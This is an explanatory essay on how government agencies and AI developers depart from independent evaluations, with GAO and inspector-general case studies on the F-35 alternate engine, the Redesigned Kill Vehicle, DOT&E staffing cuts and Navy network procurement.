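# Documented justification for decisions that depart from earlier independent evaluations

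## Independent evaluators, decision-makers and auditors

Governments and companies often ask someone outside a project to estimate its cost, test its product or judge its risks before they commit to it. Decision-makers are usually free to reject the advice, and sometimes an auditor later asks them why they did. The US approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, went through all of these steps. In November 2020, a panel of outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted against the drug. The FDA approved it in June 2021. By August, according to Regulatory Focus, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department had announced a review, citing the panel's vote as one reason.

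The FDA's accelerated approval pathway allows it to approve a drug for a serious condition based on a marker that researchers think predicts a benefit, before anyone has shown the benefit itself. In January 2025, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, which examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. In all three, the FDA had gone ahead despite concerns from its own reviewers or from independent advisory committees, and in two it had relied on analyses that were not in the manufacturer's original plan, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. Some meetings with manufacturers had no written record. The inspector general found no malfeasance and made two recommendations. The FDA agreed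 to keep better records of its dealings with manufacturers. It rejected the recommendation to send more applications to its internal accelerated approval council, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

### The three roles

Independent evaluators supply evidence through cost estimates, tests and assessments, and they do not answer to the people running the project. Project staff know the project best, but their budgets and careers depend on its going ahead, which is enough to bias an estimate even when everyone is honest. Someone who has spent six years on a missile, for example, will tend to see its last failed test as a fixable fault.

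The decision-maker is the person or board with authority to approve, cancel, switch or release. They have to weigh the evidence against matters nobody asked the evaluator about, such as what else the money could buy, how soon the users need the thing, and what the government has promised to allies or voters. A tester can report that a radio fails too often, but the decision-maker has to judge whether troops should have it anyway because the radio they carry now is worse.

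The auditor later checks whether the decision had adequate support. Audit bodies can report on decisions but cannot reverse them. In the aducanumab case, the inspector general could criticise the FDA's procedure and recommend changes to it, but had no power over the approval.

There are good reasons to keep these jobs separate. If evaluators also made the decision, everyone with an interest in the outcome would press them to change their estimates, and outsiders could no longer tell whether a high cost estimate reflected the evidence or a dislike of the project. If evaluators audited the decision, they would be ruling on whether other people had been right to disagree with them. Separation also has drawbacks. Evaluators may know little about the constraints the decision-maker faces, and auditors are slow. The aducanumab review was published more than three years after it was announced.

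A decision that does not follow an earlier independent evaluation departs from it, even if the decision-maker leaves the evaluation out of the file instead of disagreeing openly. A departure is not necessarily a fault, because the evaluator may have been wrong or circumstances may have changed. The auditor asks whether the decision-maker had adequate reasons for the departure. This is a narrower question than whether the decision was right, and it is often easier to answer if someone recorded the reasons.

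### The main offices

The Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) is responsible for independent cost estimates in the US Department of Defense. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, its director is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on these estimates. CAPE must make an estimate, or approve one made by others, for every major weapons programme before certain large decisions, including the decision to start production.

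An independent cost estimate is an estimate of a programme's full cost made outside the office that runs it. Under the U.S. Code, the full cost includes development, procurement, military construction, operation and support, and the trained people who will run and maintain the system, whichever budget pays for them. Otherwise, a programme office could make an aircraft look cheap by leaving out crews and spare parts that other budgets pay for. The estimators must also identify and evaluate alternative courses of action that might lower cost and risk, so the decision-maker receives options as well as an estimate.

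The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the abbreviation for the office) assesses whether weapons work. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the statute as Congress amended it in 2025. The statute defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". Engineers use developmental testing to find out whether a design meets its specification, but a rifle that passes can still jam when a tired soldier uses it in the rain. The Director may only advise on developmental testing.

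According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the M16's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York led Congress to create the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. The armed services also have their own testers, whose work DOT&E monitors and reviews. DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes the Navy's tester, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, as that service's only independent test command. DOT&E can send observers to tests and has a right to all the records and data it considers necessary.

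The most important audit bodies in the American cases are the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general. GAO works for Congress and examines how departments spend money and run programmes. Its audits typically rely on documents and interviews. For *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of recent staff cuts at DOT&E, GAO's auditors spent January to June 2026 going through staffing data and internal papers. They also questioned officials and sent the department a draft for comment before publishing. Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine and report to both the department's head and Congress.

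An inspector general may fail to get an answer even from inside the department. In 2021 the Air Force picked Huntsville, Alabama, as its preferred headquarters for US Space Command, the military's command for operations in space. GAO found that the Air Force repeated its analysis and confirmed the choice in June 2023, but the Secretary of the Air Force never announced a final decision, and the government chose Colorado. The DOD Office of Inspector General "could not determine why" the Secretary had made no announcement. Copp reported in *Review of decision not to award Space Command to Alabama inconclusive* that this was partly because the inspectors lacked access to senior defence officials. The case is a less clear example than the drug approval, since the Air Force was evaluating a question on which its own Secretary had a say.

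The UK National Audit Office, GAO's closest counterpart abroad, audits central government on behalf of Parliament. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. The office can report on whether a department got value for money, but by law it may not question the merits of the department's policy objectives, a limit that separates the auditor's role from the decision-maker's.

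### What "independent" means in practice

Almost no evaluator is fully independent. In practice, an evaluator's independence depends on whom it reports to, who controls its budget and staff, and whether it can publish its findings. DOT&E is a useful case because its legal protections on all these points are unusually strong, and because events in 2025 and 2026 strained them.

The reporting line has held up best. The Director of DOT&E can report a view directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance, and the law makes the whole office independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. The director of CAPE has the same direct access. Both offices are independent of the programmes they evaluate, but neither is independent of the Secretary. The President appoints the Director of DOT&E and can remove them, but must tell Congress why. An evaluator with direct access can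 also still be wrong. In 2023 Congress told the Secretary to set up a small team, separate from CAPE, to reanalyse one of CAPE's past questions at least every two years using different assumptions.

DOT&E was vulnerable to cuts in money and staff. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its civilian workforce to 30 posts and end its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the earlier number of authorised civilian posts as 126, while the breakdown by division in the appendix to GAO's report adds up to 89 for May 2025. The cut was severe by either count. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal and efficient force. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in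 August 2026 that the department had still produced no analysis to support the decision.

GAO concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff who follow individual weapons told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because the contractor that managed the data had lost its support contract. The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing.

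Much of this evidence comes from employees describing their own workload, and as Military Times points out, GAO identified a risk but did not find a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. Such a weapon would be hard to find so soon, and harder with fewer people looking. I think the finding about capacity is solid, but the consequences are still unclear. Congress evidently took the problem seriously, since the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work.

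The Director must send Congress an annual report by 31 January, with an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. The armed services may comment on the draft, but the Director can issue the report without waiting for late comments. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E took down the links to 25 years of these reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A defence official gave as the reason that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

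That worry has some basis, since a machine can piece together scattered facts that no human analyst would have time to collect. But the removal did little for security. Many of the reports had been public for years, and POGO found that they were still on the department's website on 17 August for anyone who had the addresses. POGO also argues that the removal breaks the law, because a separate statute requires the department to publish online the reports it must send to Congress. Congress can still get the reports, but it is now harder for outsiders to compare a decision to field a weapon with what its testers found.

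### Advice without a veto

Even an evaluator with all of these protections can usually only advise. The U.S. Code requires the approving official to have "considered" an independent cost estimate before a major weapons programme enters full development or production. An official who reads CAPE's estimate and then approves the programme on a lower one has met that requirement.

Auditors are in the same position. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, December 2025), a report on the Pentagon's testing policies, made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy write agreements with end users into its test plans. GAO stood by all 13. It follows up on its recommendations and publishes their status, and all 13 were still open as of March 2026.

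There is a reasonable case for not giving evaluators a veto, as the current dispute over Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, illustrates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes non-partisan estimates for Congress, put the cost at up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years, against a White House figure of $185 billion, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. But CBO had to price a "notional" design of its own. Interceptors in space made up about 70 percent of its acquisition cost, and General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, has told lawmakers that these will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. He has also argued that other outside estimates describe a larger system than the one he means to build. He may be right, and an estimate of the wrong system should not bind anyone. But CBO used a notional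 design because the department had released so few details of the real one. If a decision-maker withholds details and then faults the evaluator for lacking them, that is a weak reason for departing from the estimate.

### The same roles when a company releases an AI model

A release decision, meaning a decision to make an AI model available to staff, customers or the public, involves the same work. The developer's own safety staff do most of the testing for dangerous abilities and faulty behaviour, sometimes with help from outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The company's leadership decides whether to release the model, under procedures that vary by developer. If anyone reviews the decision afterwards, it may be a committee of the company's board or an outside reviewer engaged by the company.

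One company therefore often fills all three roles. Its safety staff may be excellent and speak their minds, but they usually report to executives who want to ship the product, set the staff's budget and choose which results to publish. Outside testers are more independent of those executives in reporting and budget, but they still tend to depend on the developer for access to the model, and the terms of that access can limit how long they have and what they may disclose. The auditor's role is most often unfilled. GAO has a legal right to a department's records, but few outside bodies have a similar right to an AI developer's. When a company releases a model against its own testers' advice, the public may therefore learn of it only if the company or one of its employees discloses it.

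## Override, omission and selective use of earlier reports

How easily an outsider can spot a departure from an evaluation depends on what the decision-maker did with it. Suppose testers report that a new army radio fails after about forty hours of use and recommend a delay, but the general in charge buys it anyway. If the general's memo records the failure rate and the recommendation, and explains that the troops' current radio is worse, the decision is an override, meaning that the decision-maker acknowledges the evaluation and decides otherwise. If the general's staff leave the test report out of the papers used to make the decision, it is an omission. If the papers quote the testers' praise for the radio's range but leave out their recommendation, it is selective use, which means citing parts of an evaluation to support a decision that contradicts its conclusions.

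These definitions do not depend on motive. Staff may leave out a report because they want to hide it or because they do not know about it, and an auditor often cannot tell which.

Nobody quotes a long report in full, so the difference between selective use and override is whether the papers disclose the evaluators' overall conclusion. A memo that dwells on a radio's range but admits that the testers recommended a delay overrides their report, though perhaps with a poor argument. Selective use is probably the hardest departure to catch, because a busy reader who sees the report cited will tend to assume that it supports the decision, whereas a missing report may prompt someone to ask where it is.

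### Decisions that resemble these departures

A decision-maker can also go against a report without rejecting any of its findings if new evidence has made the report out of date. If the manufacturer changes the radio's battery and testers then run the new version for 400 hours, the old failure rate no longer describes the radio on offer. A report's age alone is not enough; someone has to name the new fact and show that it would have changed the conclusion.

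The evaluators may have answered a different question from the one the official faces. CBO priced a notional design for Golden Dome, so an official who approves a smaller system at a lower price has not necessarily contradicted CBO.

Or the decision may depend on priorities that nobody asked the evaluators to weigh. A decision-maker can agree with them that a project is worth its cost and still cancel it because something else is worth more. The honest record would then be that the evaluation was sound and the money went to something else.

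Someone who simply dislikes a report can also use any of these reasons as an excuse, but an auditor can check them. Officials should be able to produce the new evidence or name the other priorities they claim. In 2006 the Pentagon had a defensible reason of this kind for cancelling a fighter engine, but it argued mostly on other grounds.

### The alternate engine for the Joint Strike Fighter

The Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, is a single-engine aircraft. The Pentagon planned to buy about 2,400, and large foreign sales were also expected. Pratt & Whitney makes its main engine, the F135. Starting in fiscal year 1996, Congress required the department to develop a second engine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed the second engine, the F136, to fit the same aircraft without modification. The two suppliers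 would compete for orders, and a fault in one engine would not ground every aircraft. The Pentagon requested funding for the second engine every year for a decade. In August 2005 it awarded a $2.4 billion development contract, but a few months later its budget request for fiscal year 2007 proposed cancelling the second engine.

Two congressional committee chairmen asked GAO to find out why. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006) records that officials said they had based the decision largely on studies from 1998 and 2002. Advisory groups drawn from the department and its foreign partners wrote both studies under the Navy's head of acquisition, so the groups were less independent than CAPE or DOT&E. Both groups recommended continuing with the second engine. GAO director Michael Sullivan showed in his testimony to Congress, *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), that they had also rated its benefits identically.

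| Possible benefit of a second engine | Rating in both 1998 and 2002 |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | Marginal |
| Lower development risk | No value |
| Room for later engine improvements | Marginal |
| Fleet readiness | Beneficial |
| Industrial base | Beneficial |
| International relations | Beneficial |
| Other, including more responsive contractors and better designs | Beneficial |
| Overall | Beneficial |

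The department gave Congress two reasons for cancelling the engine. It said that competition would bring no net savings and that relying on one supplier carried little operational risk. The first reason drew on the advisory groups' cost finding, shown in the top row of the table. The groups had found little to gain on cost but recommended the engine anyway because of the benefits in the lower rows. Officials used the cost finding and left out the recommendation, which is a clear case of selective use.

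GAO found that officials had also counted only savings on the engines' purchase price and ignored spare parts, maintenance and other support over the aircraft's 30-year life. Operating and support costs have traditionally made up 72 percent of a programme's life-cycle cost, according to Sullivan. The 1998 group had estimated that a 10 percent improvement in reliability could let the services skip one heavy maintenance cycle and save $3 billion. Officials also reused a 2002 break-even calculation that included money the department had since spent. They acknowledged to the auditors that they had not fully considered benefits that were harder to price.

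The second reason, low operational risk, might have justified departing from the studies if new evidence since 2002 had shown that the main engine was reliable and so made a backup less important. But when the department decided to cancel the backup, the main engine, the F135, had run for about 4,600 hours on the ground, a third of the planned total, and had never flown in the aircraft. The first flight of any version was due in October 2006, and dedicated operational testing was due in 2011.

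Officials also cited the good record of the F-22A's engine, from which Pratt & Whitney had derived the F135, but this new evidence was too weak to outweigh the two earlier studies. The F-22A's engine had completed only about 20,000 of the 200,000 flying hours at which an engine counts as mature. It was averaging 60 hours between maintenance actions. The target was 100 for its entry into service in 2002, and the eventual requirement was 200. The 1998 group had also warned that the two engines had little in common and that the F135 carried the development risk of a new fighter engine, although officials GAO interviewed disagreed about how similar the engines were.

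GAO concluded that the department cancelled the engine because it needed the money. The Air Force and the Navy had both included the engine in their first budget drafts. When the Secretary of Defense's office told them to find savings, both proposed cutting it, which would free about $2 billion over eight years. Affordability could have been a good reason to cancel. The advisory groups had said explicitly that their recommendations did not consider whether the services could afford the engine, so the department could have accepted every finding in both studies and still cancelled it. The Under Secretary for acquisition came close to this argument when he testified that two suppliers were not the most efficient use of resources. But the department's formal case still relied on claims about savings and risk, which depended on using the studies to support a decision they had recommended against.

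The Pentagon replied on 16 May 2006 that GAO's draft was "misleading in a number of respects". It argued that no data showed that competition reduced support costs, and that some of these costs would certainly rise because most parts of the two engines differed and each engine would need its own spares, tools and repair lines. Competition would not make spares much cheaper either, because nobody would buy Pratt & Whitney parts for a General Electric engine. When the Navy had introduced competition for an earlier engine, the F404, the average unit cost had not fallen. The department also objected to GAO's account of its motives, writing that officials had weighed the up-front cost against the risk of a single supplier and judged that risk manageable.

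The argument about spares is strong, but the department made it in a letter to an auditor after the budget had gone to Congress, and GAO had found no analysis of support costs behind the decision. GAO replied that the shortage of data was a reason to do a full analysis, and that doing one was the department's job. The Air Force official who had helped lead both advisory groups told the auditors that he had seen nothing since 2002 to change his mind. The decision would have been a reasoned override if officials had presented the spares argument alongside the 1998 group's $3 billion estimate in the original justification and admitted that both groups recommended the engine.

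Congress restored most of the money and ordered three new studies, one each from the Cost Analysis Improvement Group (the Pentagon's independent cost estimators before CAPE), the Institute for Defense Analyses (a non-profit research organisation that works for the department) and GAO. All three teams used the same data and finished in 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first two doubted that competition would save enough to repay its cost, while GAO thought it reasonable to expect that it would. All three agreed that a second engine would have non-financial benefits.

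From 2007, two independent studies supported the department on cost, so the conclusion it had justified so poorly in 2006 may well have been right. GAO had criticised the department as an auditor but now had its own estimate to defend, and readers of its later reports on the engine should bear that in mind.

In late 2009 the department partly updated its 2007 analysis, and the result now slightly favoured competition, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011). Christine Fox, the director of CAPE, wrote to Congress in February 2010 that two engines would cost about as much as one and that this was not a compelling case for the second. The department then put more weight on the $2.9 billion it expected to spend before competition could begin. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010) describes that figure as a rough projection, which the department's analysts thought equally likely to be too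 high or too low.

When GAO argued in 2011 for a new full analysis, Fox declined. She wrote that the costs were "significant and immediate" and the benefits "speculative", and that going over the assumptions again would be unproductive. By then the department was openly overriding its critics, saying it could not afford the alternate engine. It also had test evidence it had lacked in 2006, as the F135 had run for more than 18,000 hours, about 1,700 of them in flight. Some of the new evidence did not help its case, since the F135 had failed in ground tests in 2007 and 2008 and its price had risen 24 percent by mid-2009. A decision that began as selective use of earlier reports had become an override, because the department had changed the reason it was willing to give. It is a little awkward that Fox signed the defence of the decision as director of CAPE, the independent cost office, but CAPE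 has never been independent of the Secretary.

Congress rejected the cancellation for fiscal years 2007 to 2010, and in 2008 it passed a law requiring the Pentagon to keep funding two engines. It dropped the funding for 2011. The Pentagon terminated the programme on 25 April 2011, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce ended their self-funded work on 2 December. By the end of fiscal year 2009, Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for the second engine, which never competed for an order.

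### The Redesigned Kill Vehicle

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) rejected advice on the Redesigned Kill Vehicle much more openly. A kill vehicle is the part of an interceptor that separates from the rocket and destroys an incoming warhead by hitting it. MDA wanted a new one for the interceptors in Alaska and California that defend the United States against a limited attack by a country such as North Korea. CAPE recommended that MDA develop several subcomponent designs until it had confirmed that the main design worked. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), an October letter to Congress, MDA declined because this would lengthen development and probably delay the first deliveries. This was a clear override, and anyone could later check MDA's stated reason against what happened.

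CAPE's advice was one of many warnings, most of which concerned the decision to use commercial parts and components from a naval interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA. MDA thought these parts were mature and would save money. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a longer review from July 2020, traces the warnings back to May 2010, when specialists from Johns Hopkins University briefed the naval interceptor's contractor on specific performance risks. MDA's own engineering directorate repeatedly tried to enforce requirements that would have meant a redesign. In June 2015 the agency waived those requirements for the naval interceptor because it judged that changing the design so late would cost too much and take too long. The engineers worked for MDA, so their objections were not an independent evaluation in the sense used here, but as with CAPE's advice, the agency heard them and recorded its reason for rejecting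 them.

The kill vehicle programme then inherited the parts. In November 2015 its staff rated the same risks as highly likely, with major consequences, and noted that they could change the design later or seek waivers. At a design review in March 2017, before running the critical tests on the parts, the programme concluded that it would remove the risks almost entirely. In 2015 MDA had accepted the engineers' point but decided that fixing the problem cost too much, whereas the programme was now in effect claiming that its own work had made the warnings out of date. Preliminary test results in October 2018 showed significant performance risk.

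A member of the review's red team, a panel that looks for flaws in a plan, had warned in 2017 that the schedule left no time to recover if the fixes fell short. Defense News identified him as Michael Griffin, who became Under Secretary of Defense for research and engineering in February 2018. Griffin stopped work on the kill vehicle in May 2019 and terminated it that August. The programme therefore ended after one of the people who had warned about it gained the authority to end it, which most evaluators cannot do.

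By then MDA had spent $1.21 billion. Its estimate for development and initial production had risen from $0.87 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion, and the time to completion from 6.5 years to 10.75. A larger order accounted for less than 15 percent of the cost growth. The agency had rejected CAPE's advice in order to save time, and the schedule then grew by more than four years. This does not prove that the advice would have worked. Parallel designs would also have cost money, and they might have used the same faulty parts.

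MDA told GAO in October 2020 that active risk management had kept it aware of the technical problems until it was clear that the contractor could not solve them. GAO replied that MDA had chosen components with known risks. Both statements can be true, because an agency can track a risk closely for years and still be wrong to accept it. The kill vehicle turned out worse than the engine by most measures, but GAO could reconstruct its history more easily because MDA had given its reasons at the time and had not presented its critics as supporters.

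### Cutting the evaluator's capacity

In both cases someone had already written or delivered an evaluation. The 2025 reorganisation of DOT&E is harder to classify because it reduced the office's ability to produce evaluations.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that Hegseth's stated reason was an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. If that was right, the department could cut the office heavily and lose little, since the armed services have their own testers. But the department conducted the review itself, and it has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, took part, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

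Besides the loss of staff and data access, GAO's 2026 audit identified gaps in expertise, for example in electronic warfare, and a shortage of secure rooms for classified work. Hegseth's order also removed all but one of DOT&E's senior executive posts. Those executives had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms, which GAO found had helped persuade the services that the office mattered. The remaining staff told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". If no independent evaluator records a weapon's fault, the official who fields the weapon has no report to override.

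According to Military Times, as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's middle-tier pathway, a faster route for buying weapons. Staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational tests. The gap predates the cuts, since Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to widen oversight of these programmes, but a smaller staff will struggle to close it.

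Some programmes left DOT&E's oversight list because the office decided internally that they no longer needed its attention. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, the XM7, a new rifle, stayed on the list only for live-fire testing, which covers the lethality of weapons and the damage that vehicles and crews can survive. The services will still run their own trials. But if soldiers find that the rifle jams, there may be no DOT&E assessment to compare with the decision to issue it, and so no departure for an auditor to find.

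It seems better to limit "omission" to reports that exist and to treat the loss of evaluation capacity as a separate problem. Someone could always have commissioned one more study, so if unwritten reports counted, every decision would involve an omission. A fall in the number of departures is therefore not good news on its own. Officials may be following advice more often or receiving less of it, and telling these apart also requires counting the evaluations. DOT&E still produces them. It published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026 and maintains there that it continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations.

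DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal of older annual reports from the office's website, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. The reports went to a secure network that requires a military access card, issued only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen security, in a statement quoted by POGO. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that all the reports were unclassified and that the removal looked like an attempt to keep the public from judging whether expensive weapons work. They asked what analysis supported the removal and requested an answer by 26 August.

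Officials who decide whether to buy and field weapons can still read the reports, so the removal is not an omission as defined here. But it makes selective use harder for outsiders to detect. GAO could establish selective use in the engine case because its auditors had read the 1998 and 2002 studies and saw what the department had left out.

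## How auditors judge a departure

An agency's own account of a decision may not show that it went against earlier advice, so auditors go back to the original documents, as GAO did in the engine case.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors first work out what the decision was based on. They ask the agency for the studies, cost estimates, briefing slides and minutes that the decision-maker had at the time. Dates matter because a study finished after the decision cannot have supported it.

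Next they obtain the earlier evaluations, including any that the agency left out, and compare them with the new justification. They check whether the documents cover the same options and costs, which assumptions differ, what the evaluators concluded and what has changed since then. Suppose the testers of the army radio assumed that soldiers would change its battery once a week, while the general's staff assumed daily changes. The two groups could get different failure rates without either making a mistake, and the auditors would ask the staff why they had changed the assumption.

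The auditors also interview the officials behind the decision and, where they can, the earlier evaluators. The evaluators know whether anyone consulted them again before the decision and whether they still hold their old view.

Then the auditors test the file against published criteria, such as a law, the agency's own policy or a list of good practices. GAO publishes any written reply to its draft report, along with its response, and may follow up on its recommendations for years. Of the GAO audits described below, the audit of a bomber's antenna took about seven months, and the audits of a Navy network and of Pentagon staff cuts each took more than a year.

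### The criteria

Before the Pentagon starts a major weapons programme, it is supposed to carry out an analysis of alternatives, a study that compares the effectiveness, cost and risks of several ways to meet a need. GAO's *Best Practices for the Analysis of Alternatives Process* lists 22 practices, which run from defining the need to choosing an option. GAO compiled them from the policies of government bodies and private companies, then revised them after experts commented. The order of the practices matters because a team that picks its selection criteria after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour the option it already likes.

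GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* groups the 22 practices under four characteristics of a reliable analysis.

| Characteristic | What the auditors look for | Some of the practices |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented (5 practices) | An outsider can trace the data, methods and reasons | Record the whole process in a single document; state all assumptions |
| Comprehensive (6) | The team has left out no serious option or cost | Consider a diverse range of options; estimate costs over the full life of each |
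| Unbiased (6) | The team did not start with the answer | Weight the selection criteria in advance; quantify the benefits |
| Credible (5) | The team admits the limits of its analysis | Give a range for each cost; vary the key assumptions; get an independent review |

Independent review is the practice most relevant to departures. According to GAO's *Document and review the AOA process*, the reviewers should come from outside the programme's chain of command, and the study team should normally follow their recommendations and must record why in the exceptional case where it does not. This rule applies to the team, not the decision-maker, who must separately explain the final choice. GAO's *Select a preferred alternative* calls for a rationale clear enough for a reviewer from outside the process to follow.

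An analysis can fall short on some practices and still pass. GAO found that a 2014 analysis for a new Marine Corps amphibious vehicle fully met 15 of the 22 practices and was reliable overall. But the Marine Corps had neither updated nor referred to relevant assumptions from its earlier analyses, which made it harder for decision-makers to compare the options. Readers can easily miss an undeclared change of assumption when an analysis leaves this out.

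Many decisions involve no analysis of alternatives, so auditors need other criteria. Federal internal-control standards, which GAO writes, make agencies responsible for documenting significant events. Sometimes a law specifies what an agency must analyse before it acts.

All of these criteria concern the support for a decision. If a general buys a radio without any tests and it works well for twenty years, an auditor's finding that the purchase lacked support is still correct. A careful, well-documented purchase can also go badly.

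### The B-2 bomber's antenna

In 2005 the main contractor for the B-2, an American stealth bomber, studied where to put an antenna for a new satellite link. It preferred a mechanically steered antenna near the centre of the aircraft. In 2009 the Air Force changed both the location and the type of antenna. The contractor's study was not independent, so this was not a departure in the sense used here, but GAO examined it in the same way. GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (2010) reaches a different conclusion on each change.

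The 2005 study had not examined the structural risk of installing the antenna in depth. An Air Force study in 2009 did, and found that a position towards the rear would be much less risky. A panel of Air Force experts and a separate assessment led by a former B-2 structural engineer reached the same view. GAO concluded that the change of location "appears reasonable".

The mechanical antenna was too big for the new position, so the remaining candidates were an antenna that steers its beam electronically and a hybrid of the two technologies. The 2009 study found both workable but did not compare their cost or schedule. The Air Force told the contractor that it preferred the electronic type. The contractor then asked eight potential suppliers about electronic antennas only, and gave the work to one of its sister divisions. The Air Force approved the concept in October 2009. The only cost-benefit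 analysis was done in February 2010 and addressed whether to pay for two competing prototypes of the type already chosen.

GAO found that the Air Force had not supported its choice of antenna type, but did not say the choice was wrong. The expert panel had called the electronic antenna defensible and thought the link needed that technology for at least part of its work, but warned that considering only that type might have ruled out cheaper, less risky options. GAO made no formal recommendations, but suggested developing more than one type as a fallback because the electronic technology was immature and the link was already about three and a half years behind the date when the military needed it.

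### The Navy's network

The Next Generation Enterprise Network (NGEN) was to replace the computer network used by the US Navy and Marine Corps, at a cost of about $50 billion through 2025. An analysis of alternatives, finished in April 2009, compared four ways to buy it. They ranged from one main contract, as before, to several contracts that the government would have to coordinate. In June 2010 the Pentagon approved a fifth way, with more contracts than any of the four. GAO's *Information Technology* (2011) compares them:

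| Approach | Contractual relationships to manage | Estimated cost, fiscal years 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3 | $10.3 billion |
| Improved status quo | 3 | $10.8 billion |
| Several contracts | 10 | $10.8 billion |
| More contracts | 15 | $10.7 billion |
| Approach chosen | 21 | $15.6 billion |

CAPE, the Pentagon's cost office, had approved the analysis in December 2009. Its officials told GAO that the chosen approach was "an appropriate evolution" of those in the analysis, and that other changes, such as introducing the network in stages, offset the extra risk. GAO asked for analysis to support these claims but had received none by the time it published its report.

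The $4.7 billion gap between the chosen approach and the most expensive alternative probably reflects more than price. The Navy had adjusted the $15.6 billion estimate for risk, but the four earlier estimates left out the schedule and performance risks of using many contracts. The chosen approach also had a different timetable. A like-for-like comparison might have shown a smaller gap, but the Navy had not made one.

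A team of independent reviewers went through the analysis's cost model line by line, but the analysts did not fully address about 69 percent of the team's comments. The reviewers told GAO that they had no authority to insist on changes. Nobody asked them to check the final version of the model, and they saw the final report only after the Navy had sent it to CAPE for approval. Officials who worked on the analysis blamed these problems on a deadline for issuing requests for proposals, but senior Navy and Pentagon officials denied that time had affected the analysis's quality.

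GAO recommended that the Pentagon compare its chosen approach with all viable alternatives and limit spending on the network until it had done so. The Pentagon partly agreed to the review but gave no sign that it would reconsider the approach. It refused to limit spending, arguing that it already had adequate oversight and that a pause would harm naval operations. It also had reason to hurry, because the contract that kept the old network running was due to end in April 2014.

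Senators Claire McCaskill and Susan Collins then asked GAO to look again, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. GAO's *Next Generation Enterprise Network* (2012) found that the Navy had revised its approach without redoing the analysis. A draft study from February 2012 compared the revised approach only with the status quo.

### The Pentagon's civilian workforce

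The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by about 78,000 people, or 9.9 percent, during 2025. Federal law bars the Secretary of Defense from reducing planned civilian staffing without an appropriate analysis of the effects on workload, force structure, lethality, readiness, operational effectiveness, stress on the military and full costs. No single earlier evaluation had advised against the reduction, so the auditors had to find out whether anyone had done the required analysis.

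GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) first covers ordinary planned reductions in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Of the 14 parts of the department it examined, 11 said they had done the analysis, but only the Missile Defense Agency could produce documents covering all seven effects. The other three said their reductions did not require the analysis, in some cases because they had only moved posts elsewhere. Air Force officials said many offices had contributed to the analysis, partly by email, and that there were no formal documents.

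For the 2025 cuts, GAO examined 12 parts of the department. Most had done some analysis, largely to argue that particular posts should be exempt. This analysis could identify the staff an office most needed to keep, but not the effects of losing the others. The National Guard did no analysis under the law for one of the resignation schemes because it had requested no exemptions. Officials also complained of short deadlines and bad data. About 550 Army employees said they had been listed by mistake as having applied to resign, and officials suspected that some out-of-office replies had been counted as applications.

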